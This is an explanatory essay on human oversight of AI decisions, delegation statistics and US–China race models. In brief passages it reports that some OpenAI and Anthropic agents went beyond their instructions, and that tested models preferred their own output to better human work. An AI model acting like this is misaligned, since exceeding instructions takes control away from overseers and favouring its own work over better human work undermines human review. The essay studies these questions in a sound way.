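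Green wants public agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before an agency could use the algorithm. He argues that an agency should improve or drop any algorithm that nobody would trust without a human check.

His argument is strong against rules that merely require a person to be present, but weaker against human review in general. He does not propose leaving decisions to machines. He cites one study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that better design could improve oversight, though he doubts it would solve the problem. An agency that treats approvals as a formality might treat written justifications the same way, so his remedy also depends on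 someone checking the evidence.

### Designs that make people check

One way to counter automation bias is to have people judge the case before they see the AI's answer. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight sleep specialists who searched recordings for brief disruptions of sleep. The specialists either had the AI's help from the start or used it to check their finished work. When they used it as a check, an AI that explained its answers improved their median performance by about 30 per cent compared with one that did not. Checking afterwards also made their total counts more accurate.

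However, it took longer, and most of the specialists preferred to have help from the start. Eight people is a very small sample. Kraft and colleagues also measured accuracy against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so specialists could improve their scores just by agreeing with the AI more. Berger's data suggest that judging first also makes people slower to accept good advice. Judging first keeps the person's judgement independent, which is necessary for a real check, but it does not guarantee a better decision.

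Reviewers also need time and the authority to refuse. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one officer can check 24 contracts in a four-hour morning, so a bank with 200 to check that morning needs nine officers. A bank that will not pay for nine could send the 24 most doubtful contracts to one officer and openly let the AI decide the rest. Applicants would then at least know which decisions a person had made, and the bank could not blame the officer for the others.

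Overriding an AI's recommendation should not require much more work than approving it. Some agencies make staff justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives busy staff a reason to accept the recommendation. An agency could avoid the imbalance by asking for a short written reason for either decision, or by having supervisors examine a random sample of approvals and overrides.

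Holstein and colleagues paid one group of people a bonus for each correct answer they worked out without accepting an AI's suggestion. A second group could earn a larger bonus, but only where the AI had low confidence. People accepted 51 per cent of suggestions outright when there was no bonus, compared with 13 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second. But many people in the first group chose to "solve" the task and then gave the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus.

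The bonuses changed accuracy much less, from 64.3 per cent without a bonus to 63.2 per cent with the general bonus and 65.3 per cent with the targeted one. On photographs where people usually do better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from about 50 to 57 per cent. Holstein and colleagues report this gain (0.25 standard deviations) as statistically significant, but with only 60 people in each group it could well be due to chance. The experiment shows that payment can easily make people rely less on AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they then make better decisions.

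### Auditing overrides

Organisations can also measure how often people override the AI, but the rate alone is a poor measure of how well they review its decisions. Suppose an AI system gets 950 of 1,000 loan decisions right, and two officers each override 50. One officer could correct all 50 errors while the other reverses 50 correct decisions, and their override rates would be the same.

| | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Right in the end |
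|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 40 | 10 | 980 |
| Second officer | 5 | 45 | 910 |

Both officers override the AI in 5 per cent of cases, but only the first improves on it. Under some official guidance, decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Treating the override rate as a target would encourage overrides like the second officer's. If the AI were wrong in 1 per cent of cases, even a perfect reviewer would override it only 1 per cent of the time.

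Counting corrected errors is difficult because a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It can instead plant test cases with known answers among the real ones. Airports similarly add images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans of bags to see whether staff notice. A bank might plant 20 applications in which the AI's recommendation is clearly wrong, for instance because the AI read a yearly salary as a monthly one, and 20 difficult applications in which the recommendation is right.

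### A test for real approval

To find out whether an approval is real, one can ask five questions about the person who gives it.

| Question | Signs of real approval | Signs of nominal approval |
|---|---|---|
| What can they see? | The original documents, and facts the AI lacks | Only the score or recommendation |
| How long do they have? | Long enough to work through a doubtful case | Less time than it takes to read the file |
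| Can they do the task themselves? | They regularly decide some cases without AI, and do it well | They have not done so for years |
| What happens if they refuse? | The refusal stands, and honest mistakes cost them the same either way | They need extra permission, or take more blame |
| What do they do with planted cases? | They catch most errors and leave most correct decisions alone | They approve nearly everything, or override at random |

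The last question matters most, because a reviewer can have every document and plenty of time and still not look at them. The first four help explain a bad result and show what to change.

Suppose the loan officer who approves 200 contracts in a morning catches none of the 20 planted errors. An officer who catches 14 per cent of such errors would miss all 20 only about one time in 20, so this officer's true rate is very probably lower. The bank could give the officer fewer contracts and more time, then plant another 20 errors. If the officer still catches none, the AI is deciding those loans, and the bank should hold the AI to the standards it would apply to a system that acts alone.

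## How much do people delegate to AI today?

A bank can plant errors to test whether its loan officers check an AI system's work, but nobody can run that test on everyone who uses a chatbot, so the next best evidence is AI companies' usage records. Anthropic has published figures on the use of Claude in its Economic Index since February 2025. They measure fairly well how much of a task people hand over, but show very little about what people do with the result.

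### Five kinds of conversation

For the first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used Claude to sort conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 into five types, so that researchers saw only totals. The types form two groups: automation, in which the AI completes the task with little input from the user, and augmentation, in which the user and the AI work on it together.

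| Type | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user asks Claude to format a technical document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The user pastes in one error message after another until a program runs |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude revise a marketing strategy |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks Claude to check a database query they wrote |

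By this count, 57 per cent of conversations were augmentation and 43 per cent were automation.

The groups depend on how much the user contributes during the conversation, not on who makes the decision. If a tenant asks Claude for a letter of complaint to a landlord and leaves after getting a draft, the conversation counts as automation. But the tenant may then rewrite the letter or decide not to complain, in which case Claude has only supported the decision. Handa and colleagues could not see what users did with Claude's answers, so they think the true share of augmentation may be higher.

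The error can also go the other way. If a borrower asks Claude to explain two loans and then takes whichever one it seems to favour, the conversation counts as "learning", and therefore as augmentation, even though the borrower has barely decided anything.

The line between augmentation and automation is also blurred. The first edition's example of task iteration, which counts as augmentation, has a user responding to a draft with "Good start, but can we add some concrete metrics?" The June 2026 edition's example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation, has a user asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. In both cases, someone reads a draft and asks for a change.

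### A rise in 2025, then a partial return

Later editions repeated the exercise and also covered how businesses use Claude through the API, which lets a company's software send requests without anyone typing in a chat window.

| Data from | Automation in chat | Augmentation in chat | Automation in API traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 41% | 56% | Not covered |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
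| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | Sharply lower |

The first row uses Anthropic's later figures, which differ slightly from the original 57 and 43 per cent. The chat shares do not add up to 100 per cent because some conversations fit neither group.

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation in chat for the first time. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that directive conversations had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in about eight months. They suggested this was because better models needed fewer corrections, or because users had learned to trust Claude with whole tasks.

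Three months later, directive conversations had fallen to 32 per cent, and augmentation was again more common than automation. Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, had encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. The company still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, but at a slower pace than it had appeared in August.

Part of the change may come from switching the model that classifies the conversations. When Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify the August conversations, they got 49 per cent automation, but an older model, Sonnet 3.7, gave 45 per cent for the same data. Anthropic changed the classifier again for November, and automation fell by four points, no more than the gap between those two models. The seven-point fall in directive conversations is somewhat better evidence of a real change, especially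 as it appeared across many occupations.

The February 2026 figures barely differ from November's. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports an augmentation share of 53 per cent, and Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an unofficial summary, puts automation at 44 per cent. Chat use has therefore stayed close to evenly split between the two throughout, and a difference of a few points either way means little.

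Overall delegation can also rise while the figure for chat stays steady. According to Anthropic (2026), programming work has been moving from chat to Claude Code, which runs through the API. Suppose 45 of 100 chat conversations are automation. If ten of those 45 move to Claude Code, automation's share of chat falls from 45 to 39 per cent (35 of 90), although nobody is delegating less.

### Business traffic

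Companies that build Claude into their own software delegate much more than people using chat. In August 2025, 12 per cent of API records showed augmentation. Automation was more common than augmentation for 97 per cent of tasks in the API data, compared with 47 per cent in chat, so differences in the work businesses do don't fully explain the gap.

But the API figures probably overstate automation. Each record contains only one request and its answer, even when they come from the middle of a longer exchange, so the classifier cannot detect whether a person corrected the previous answer or rejected this one. A company's software may also send the output to an employee for approval. A group of uses that Anthropic labels automated trading and market operations at least doubled its share of API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. This group includes proposing investments and informing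 traders about the market, which is decision support if the trader then decides.

The sharp fall in API automation in February 2026 is hard to interpret. PPC Land attributes it to a shift in how workflows were classified. Another possible reason is the growth of Claude Code, which splits a programming job into many small requests. Each request is recorded as a separate task, so the mix of records can change even if people delegate the same work as before.

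### Experienced users

In chat, long-standing Claude users delegate less than newer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if people delegated more as they learned to trust AI. In a February 2026 sample, 29 per cent of conversations were directive among people who had signed up at least six months earlier, compared with 38 per cent among newer users. The long-standing users also revised work with Claude more often and succeeded in more of their conversations, 73 per cent compared with 67 per cent. The difference in success rates shrank to about four percentage points after Anthropic adjusted for task, model, country and purpose.

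This is only moderate evidence that close collaboration works better, because Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it before the sample was taken. It does count against the idea that people simply delegate more as they gain experience.

In Claude Code, experience has a different effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.) They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. The same person may work both ways, drafting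 a difficult memo with Claude in chat while an agent fixes a program in another window.

### One prompt or thirteen rounds

The newest edition of the Economic Index, from June 2026, gives no overall split between automation and augmentation. Anthropic explains that Claude now spends more of its time working as an agent on long tasks, which chat transcripts don't fully capture. The edition instead compares Claude Code with chat and Cowork, a product that brings similar agents to people who don't program.

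For this comparison, Claude rated each conversation from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme") for how much it left Claude to decide. Anthropic keeps this measure of autonomy separate from automation. Translating a paragraph into French, for example, is highly automated but involves little autonomy, because the original text largely determines the result. Calculations also scored low. Websites, games and presentations scored high, because there are many acceptable ways to make them.

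Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 types of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of the difference arose because people make different things with Claude Code, and the rest because they delegate more of the same work. Blog posts are the clearest example. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Thirteen rounds give a person 12 chances to change the argument before the final version, whereas Claude chooses nearly everything in a post written from one prompt, though the person can still reject it.

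Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's most capable models much more often, but that explains only part of the difference. Among conversations that used Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The gap doesn't prove that Claude Code causes people to delegate, because people who already want to hand over a whole job will tend to choose it.

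People seem to stay involved in more valuable work, at least in chat and Cowork. Anthropic matched work conversations to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. In the best-paid group, Claude produced 34 per cent more per turn, but users also took 53 per cent more turns.

However, the types of output for which people delegated most to Claude also tended to use the most computing (a correlation of 0.68). If we measured AI use by computing rather than by the number of conversations, delegated work would make up a larger share.

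### What people who delegate expect

For the June edition, Anthropic also surveyed users and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's recent sessions. Those with a larger share of automated sessions thought AI could do more of their work. They were also more optimistic about its effect on their jobs over the next year, including their pay, job security and how meaningful their work would be.

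Delegating may have shown these people what AI can do, or people who already liked AI may have been more willing to delegate. Anthropic found much the same pattern after controlling for how long each person had used Claude, but length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm. Heavy delegators were about as likely as others to report that they were learning more with AI. They may still have been losing skills, since someone can learn a lot about managing agents while forgetting how to write a program.

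The survey is a poor guide to the public because its sample probably leans towards people who delegate more than most. Anthropic invited Claude users at random, but they chose whether to answer, and the researchers excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the roughly three-week period. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up roughly 30 per cent of the sample, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. Only 12 per cent of respondents were women, who had a lower share of automated sessions than men in similar occupations.

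Even in this group, most people did not want AI simply to take over. When Anthropic asked what they hoped the economy would look like in ten years, over half described working with AI or keeping a meaningful career. Just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs, and many evidently wanted both.

### Asking and doing in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has a much broader range of users than Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and outside economists, classified messages by what the user wanted. About 49 per cent were "asking", or seeking information or advice. About 40 per cent were "doing", or requesting work such as an email or some code, and 11 per cent were "expressing", where the user wanted neither. Among work-related messages, 56 per cent were "doing".

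These categories do not match Anthropic's. Someone who improves an email with ChatGPT over ten messages may send ten "doing" messages, while the Economic Index would probably count the exchange as one case of augmentation. "Doing" also includes drafts that the user then judges. The share of "asking" is therefore the clearest result, because people who want advice usually still make the decision themselves. It suggests that about half of ChatGPT use was decision support, even on a strict definition. But the data end in mid-2025 and cover only chat, so they miss most of the growth in agents.

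### How long agents work alone

Most agents still work alone only briefly. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew quickly. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

More recent figures cover Anthropic's staff, who probably delegate more than almost anyone. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. This counts only agents that employees direct, not those that run entirely by themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. In March, according to the same article, the two kinds of agents together worked more hours than employees for the first time.

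At six agent-hours for every hour an employee works, someone with an eight-hour day could have six agents running all day or start 48 one-hour jobs, so the ratio doesn't measure how long each agent works unsupervised. It also doesn't measure the value of the work, since an agent can spend an hour on something nobody needs. Still, an employee who directs 48 hours of work a day cannot follow it closely. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Many employees now spend time building tools to keep track of their agents.

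The agents often wait for people too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions occurred because an agent needed input from a person. Human input is again the slow step, even at a company with unusually strong reasons to remove it. Staff can answer the agents faster by reading less, which would mean approving more work without properly checking it, or they can let the agents ask less often. Either choice carries some risk, because both OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that their agents had sometimes gone beyond their instructions.

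### What agents could do if people let them

People may delegate more or less than AI can handle. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's ability by how long a task it can complete. It times skilled people on mostly software tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put this "time horizon" at just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that leading models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

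By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The range was wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. Stronger models have come out since.

A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. An agent might finish a day's programming in 40 minutes, so the short turns in Claude Code do not show that people give it only small jobs. A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for many purposes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon fell to about 15 minutes when METR raised the required success rate to 80 per cent.

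Whether half is good enough depends on how quickly someone can check the result. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and instructing it and checking its work takes c hours. If the person does the task themselves whenever the agent fails, delegating takes c + (1 − p)T hours on average, so it saves time when

pT > c.

Delegating an eight-hour task to an agent that succeeds half the time saves time on average if giving instructions and checking the work take less than four hours. A programmer can often check code in minutes by running a set of tests. Checking a market analysis might mean repeating most of it, so the agent would have to be right nearly every time to be worth using.

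The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work, many of them of this second kind (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

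On research tasks, Epoch found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model replace the human reviewer of its work. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The test covers only one organisation's work, and other employers might accept a lower standard. But the results suggest why people might keep revising a report with an AI that they would trust to write a program.

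### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The balance between advising and acting can also change within a single project. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). By his own account, Alpöge guided the approach at first, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

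None of the usual labels fits the whole project, because Claude's role changed along the way. A person guided the early work, as Licklider would have wanted, but by the end Claude was well ahead of its supervisor. The Economic Index might have classified the early exchanges as augmentation and the last ones as automation.

Nobody had to follow Claude's reasoning to trust the result, because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It had 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A version posted on 25 November has only 76,000 lines, which would take less than a day to read at the same pace. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic,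 describes computer checks that confirmed this version too in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

People still had to confirm that the statement Lean had checked was the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a far smaller job than reading the proof. A good set of tests gives a programmer a similar check, though tests can miss faults that Lean would catch. Epoch, by contrast, had to grade its models' work by hand.

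## Does competition between states push AI towards autonomy?

Competition between states affects AI in several ways, most of which do not by themselves give AI more decisions to make. But a government may let AI act alone before anyone can properly check its work, because it fears that a rival will do so first. Officials in Washington describe AI as a race with China, and a race seems to leave little time for human approval.

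### Three effects of rivalry

Competition between states can speed up AI development, reduce spending on safety, and increase delegation, but only more delegation makes AI more autonomous. Suppose a country uses an AI system to defend its power grid against hackers from a rival state. The government might pay for a more capable model, or cut the model's testing from six months to one, which makes its warnings less reliable. In both cases, engineers still decide what to do about each warning. If the government lets the system disconnect suspicious computers without asking anyone, the system acts on its own instead of supporting the engineers' decisions.

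These effects interact. Faster development produces agents good enough to be worth using, and it gives attackers better agents too. If an attacker's agent needs two minutes to reach the controls of a power station, and an engineer needs ten to approve a response, the approval comes too late. Keeping a slow human step is therefore riskier for a country, which might lose its electricity, than for a company, which loses some profit. But cutting back on safety can reduce delegation, because engineers who have seen a badly tested system cut power to a hospital will want to approve its next action.

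### A model of the race

The best-known model of such a race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about safety. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

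A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Precautions can change a team's score by at most 1, so μ measures how much skill matters relative to precautions. If μ is 10, a skilled team can usually win without skipping precautions, while if μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by skipping them.

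Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, se/μ = 1/n, which gives

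s = μ / (en)

or total safety if μ is at least en. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With μ = 1, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

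More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

The United States and China know a good deal about each other's AI, so the last column probably fits them best. In that case, the leader cuts its safety only until the second team would rather lose than take the risks needed to win. This happens at

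s = Δ / e

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. A bigger lead therefore makes the leader safer, which supports one argument for restricting sales of American chips to China. The American lead in the most advanced models is only "mere months", according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But restrictions may also increase enmity. If they raise Δ from 0.3 to 0.4 and e from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

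Nobody has measured μ or e for real countries, so the percentages only illustrate how the risk changes. The model also leaves out a lot. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that every team chooses its level of safety only once, and that a disaster is equally bad for all of them. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which precautions slow a team down as well as costing money, and a reckless team suffers its own disasters. In that model, the distance to the goal affects whether a team benefits from being reckless.

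Armstrong's model has no variable for how much rivals delegate to AI, which is its biggest omission for the question of whether AI will advise or act. In the model, the winning AI could be either a tool that answers questions or an agent that runs a ministry. So the model explains why rivals might neglect safety, but not why they would let AI make more decisions.

### Two states decide whether to delegate

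In a simpler game that is directly about delegation, two rival states each choose whether people or AI will make the decisions in an area where speed matters, such as defending computer networks. The table gives one state's scores, and the other state's scores work the same way.

| | Rival keeps human decision | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human decision | 3 | 1 |
| Delegate | 4 | 2 |

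If the rival keeps decisions with humans, delegating earns a state 4 instead of 3. If the rival delegates, delegating earns 2 instead of 1. Each state therefore does better by delegating whatever the other does, but both then get 2 when they could have had 3 by keeping decisions with humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same dilemma, applied to the speed of development, as central to the case for racing, which it then disputes.

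Now suppose the AI is unreliable, and its mistakes cost any state that delegates 2 points.

| | Rival keeps human decision | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human decision | 3 | 1 |
| Delegate | 2 | 0 |

Keeping decisions with humans is now better for each state whatever its rival does, so neither needs a treaty to hold back. But this holds only while the AI is unreliable, so research that makes AI more reliable brings the dilemma back. Speed gains a state 1 point in either column, so delegating becomes the better choice once the expected loss from mistakes falls below 1 point. If a serious failure would lose a state 20 points, states will start delegating when the probability of such a failure drops below 5 per cent.

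Mutual delegation would be bad only if it left both states worse off than if neither delegated. It might, if two fast AI systems can escalate a dispute before anyone intervenes. But if AI made much better decisions than people, mutual delegation might be worth 5 points to each state, and there would be no dilemma.

The outcome also depends on who suffers from the AI's mistakes. Suppose each delegating state bears only half a point of the damage its AI causes, and its rival bears the other 1.5, perhaps because the system wrongly blames the rival for an attack and shuts down its computers. A state that delegates alone then gets 3.5, still more than the 3 it would get if both held back. If its rival delegates, a state gets 0 by delegating too and −0.5 by holding back. Both states will therefore delegate and get 0. A bank that does not pay for its customers' losses has the same reason to drop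 a useful review.

If the AI is reliable, the states could agree to keep humans making the decisions, but each would gain by cheating and delegating them to AI. Suppose inspectors catch cheating with probability d, and the rival then delegates as well. Cheating is worth 4(1 − d) + 2d = 4 − 2d on average, compared with 3 when both states keep the agreement, so a state does better by complying only if inspectors catch more than half of all cheating.

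Rival states would find it hard to verify that humans approve the decisions of each other's AI systems. Inspectors can count missiles and large data centres, but an operator can switch off an approval step in seconds. Even finding a person at the screen would prove little, because that person might approve everything without checking it. A bank can plant errors to test whether its own loan officers catch them, but few governments would let a rival run that test on their network defences.

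### What Washington has asked for

If rivalry pushed states mainly towards autonomy, their national strategies should show it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) treats AI as a contest. It opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes its aim as supremacy in the race with China.

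Most of *America's AI Action Plan* is about building AI quickly and using it widely. The headings on the government's page for the plan include removing regulation and accelerating adoption in government and defence. They also include research on interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and control, and better ways to evaluate models.

The plan comes closest to favouring delegation in its defence measures. They include a process to "pinpoint and automate priority workflows", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, and a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025). But a workflow may be as simple as processing travel claims, and tests on a proving ground can show that a system isn't ready to act alone.

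By autumn 2026, the language had become more ambitious. On 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that on the same day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

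A new task force has 120 days to work out a policy. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, said nobody in the administration disagreed that "we need to win". However, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a divided group. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff have encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Others fear that oversight would slow development. The dispute is about speed and safety, the first two effects of rivalry, and hardly touches on how many decisions officials should delegate to AI.

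### China's targets and rules

China's State Council launched the country's main AI programme, "AI Plus", in August 2025. It aims for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The programme covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation.

These are still targets for adoption, not autonomy. An agent that asks for approval before every payment counts towards the 90 per cent just as one that never asks does. China's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which a government expert committee issued in 2021, state that people must keep full power to decide, be able to stop an AI system at any time, and always keep AI under human control.

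The norms are guidance, and "human control" is a loose term. An official who can switch a system off controls it in one sense, even if it decides a million cases a day while it is on. The Chinese government is also partly concerned with its own control over AI. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require the output to uphold "core socialist values", which limits what a chatbot can tell citizens but doesn't give them more say in decisions.

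Officially, both countries' first aim is wide adoption of AI, with some control, and neither makes autonomy a goal. But wide adoption can lead to autonomy without anyone planning it. If a ministry uses AI to process ten times as many applications with the same staff, its officials will have to approve most of them unread or let the system decide.

### From nuclear weapons to "super intelligence"

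The clearest limit the United States and China have agreed on concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. This fits the two-state game, because a mistaken launch would harm a state far more than speed could help it, especially if the state has submarines that can survive a first attack and retaliate later.

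The statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could still let AI detect an attack or recommend a response. If an AI system showed that missiles would land in ten minutes, a president would still formally make the decision, but would have almost no way to check the warning.

Trump and Xi have since discussed AI more broadly. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Nearly two months later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China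 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced a much bigger step, telling CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The Chinese account is vaguer. In the state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), Xi calls for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the report doesn't mention an agreement on military operations. The governments have worded their agreements differently before. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes texts from after the September summit in which the White House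 reported that both governments would call the technology "super intelligence", while China's State Council kept writing "AI".

Even if Beijing confirms Bessent's version, its effect will depend largely on what counts as "major" and "involved". A general who approves a whole campaign is involved in it, and so is an operator who watches a screen and could intervene. Trump also used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The talks are good evidence that both governments want to appear in control of AI, but weaker evidence that either has given up anything it wanted to do.

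### Why rivals might hold back

Governments have their own reasons to keep people in charge. They want their orders obeyed, and an AI system that exceeds its instructions, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents sometimes have, could start a conflict its government didn't want. But wanting orders obeyed can also favour delegating to AI. A ruler who fears a coup may trust software more than generals, because generals can refuse an order.

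The race may also be less intense than politicians suggest. *Against racing to AGI* argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. China's adoption targets are limited evidence that the race is less intense. China can meet them without building the world's most capable model, but its government could also be pursuing that aim without publicising it.

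Beliefs about the race can themselves cause states to delegate decisions to AI. Suppose that, in the earlier two-state game, unreliability lowers a delegating state's payoff by 1.5 points, and a state that keeps human decision-making while the other delegates gets 0 points instead of 1.

| | Rival keeps human decision | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human decision | 3 | 0 |
| Delegate | 2.5 | 0.5 |

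Each state now prefers to keep decisions with humans if its rival does the same, and delegates to AI only if it expects the rival to delegate. If p is the chance that the rival keeps decisions with humans, doing the same has an expected payoff of 3p, and delegating has one of 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p), so a state should keep decisions with humans when p is above one half. A politician who convinces each state that the other is about to delegate could cause both to do so.

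Talks are far more useful in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither state wants to delegate decisions to AI if it trusts the other not to, so a channel for discussing incidents or a visit to a command centre might be enough to reassure them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each would delegate even if it were certain that the other would not, and only inspections and penalties could stop it. Much of the disagreement about AI races depends on which game the states are playing, which may differ between nuclear weapons and computer networks.

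Some researchers think the danger itself will restrain both sides. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a model in which fear of coming second makes players race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

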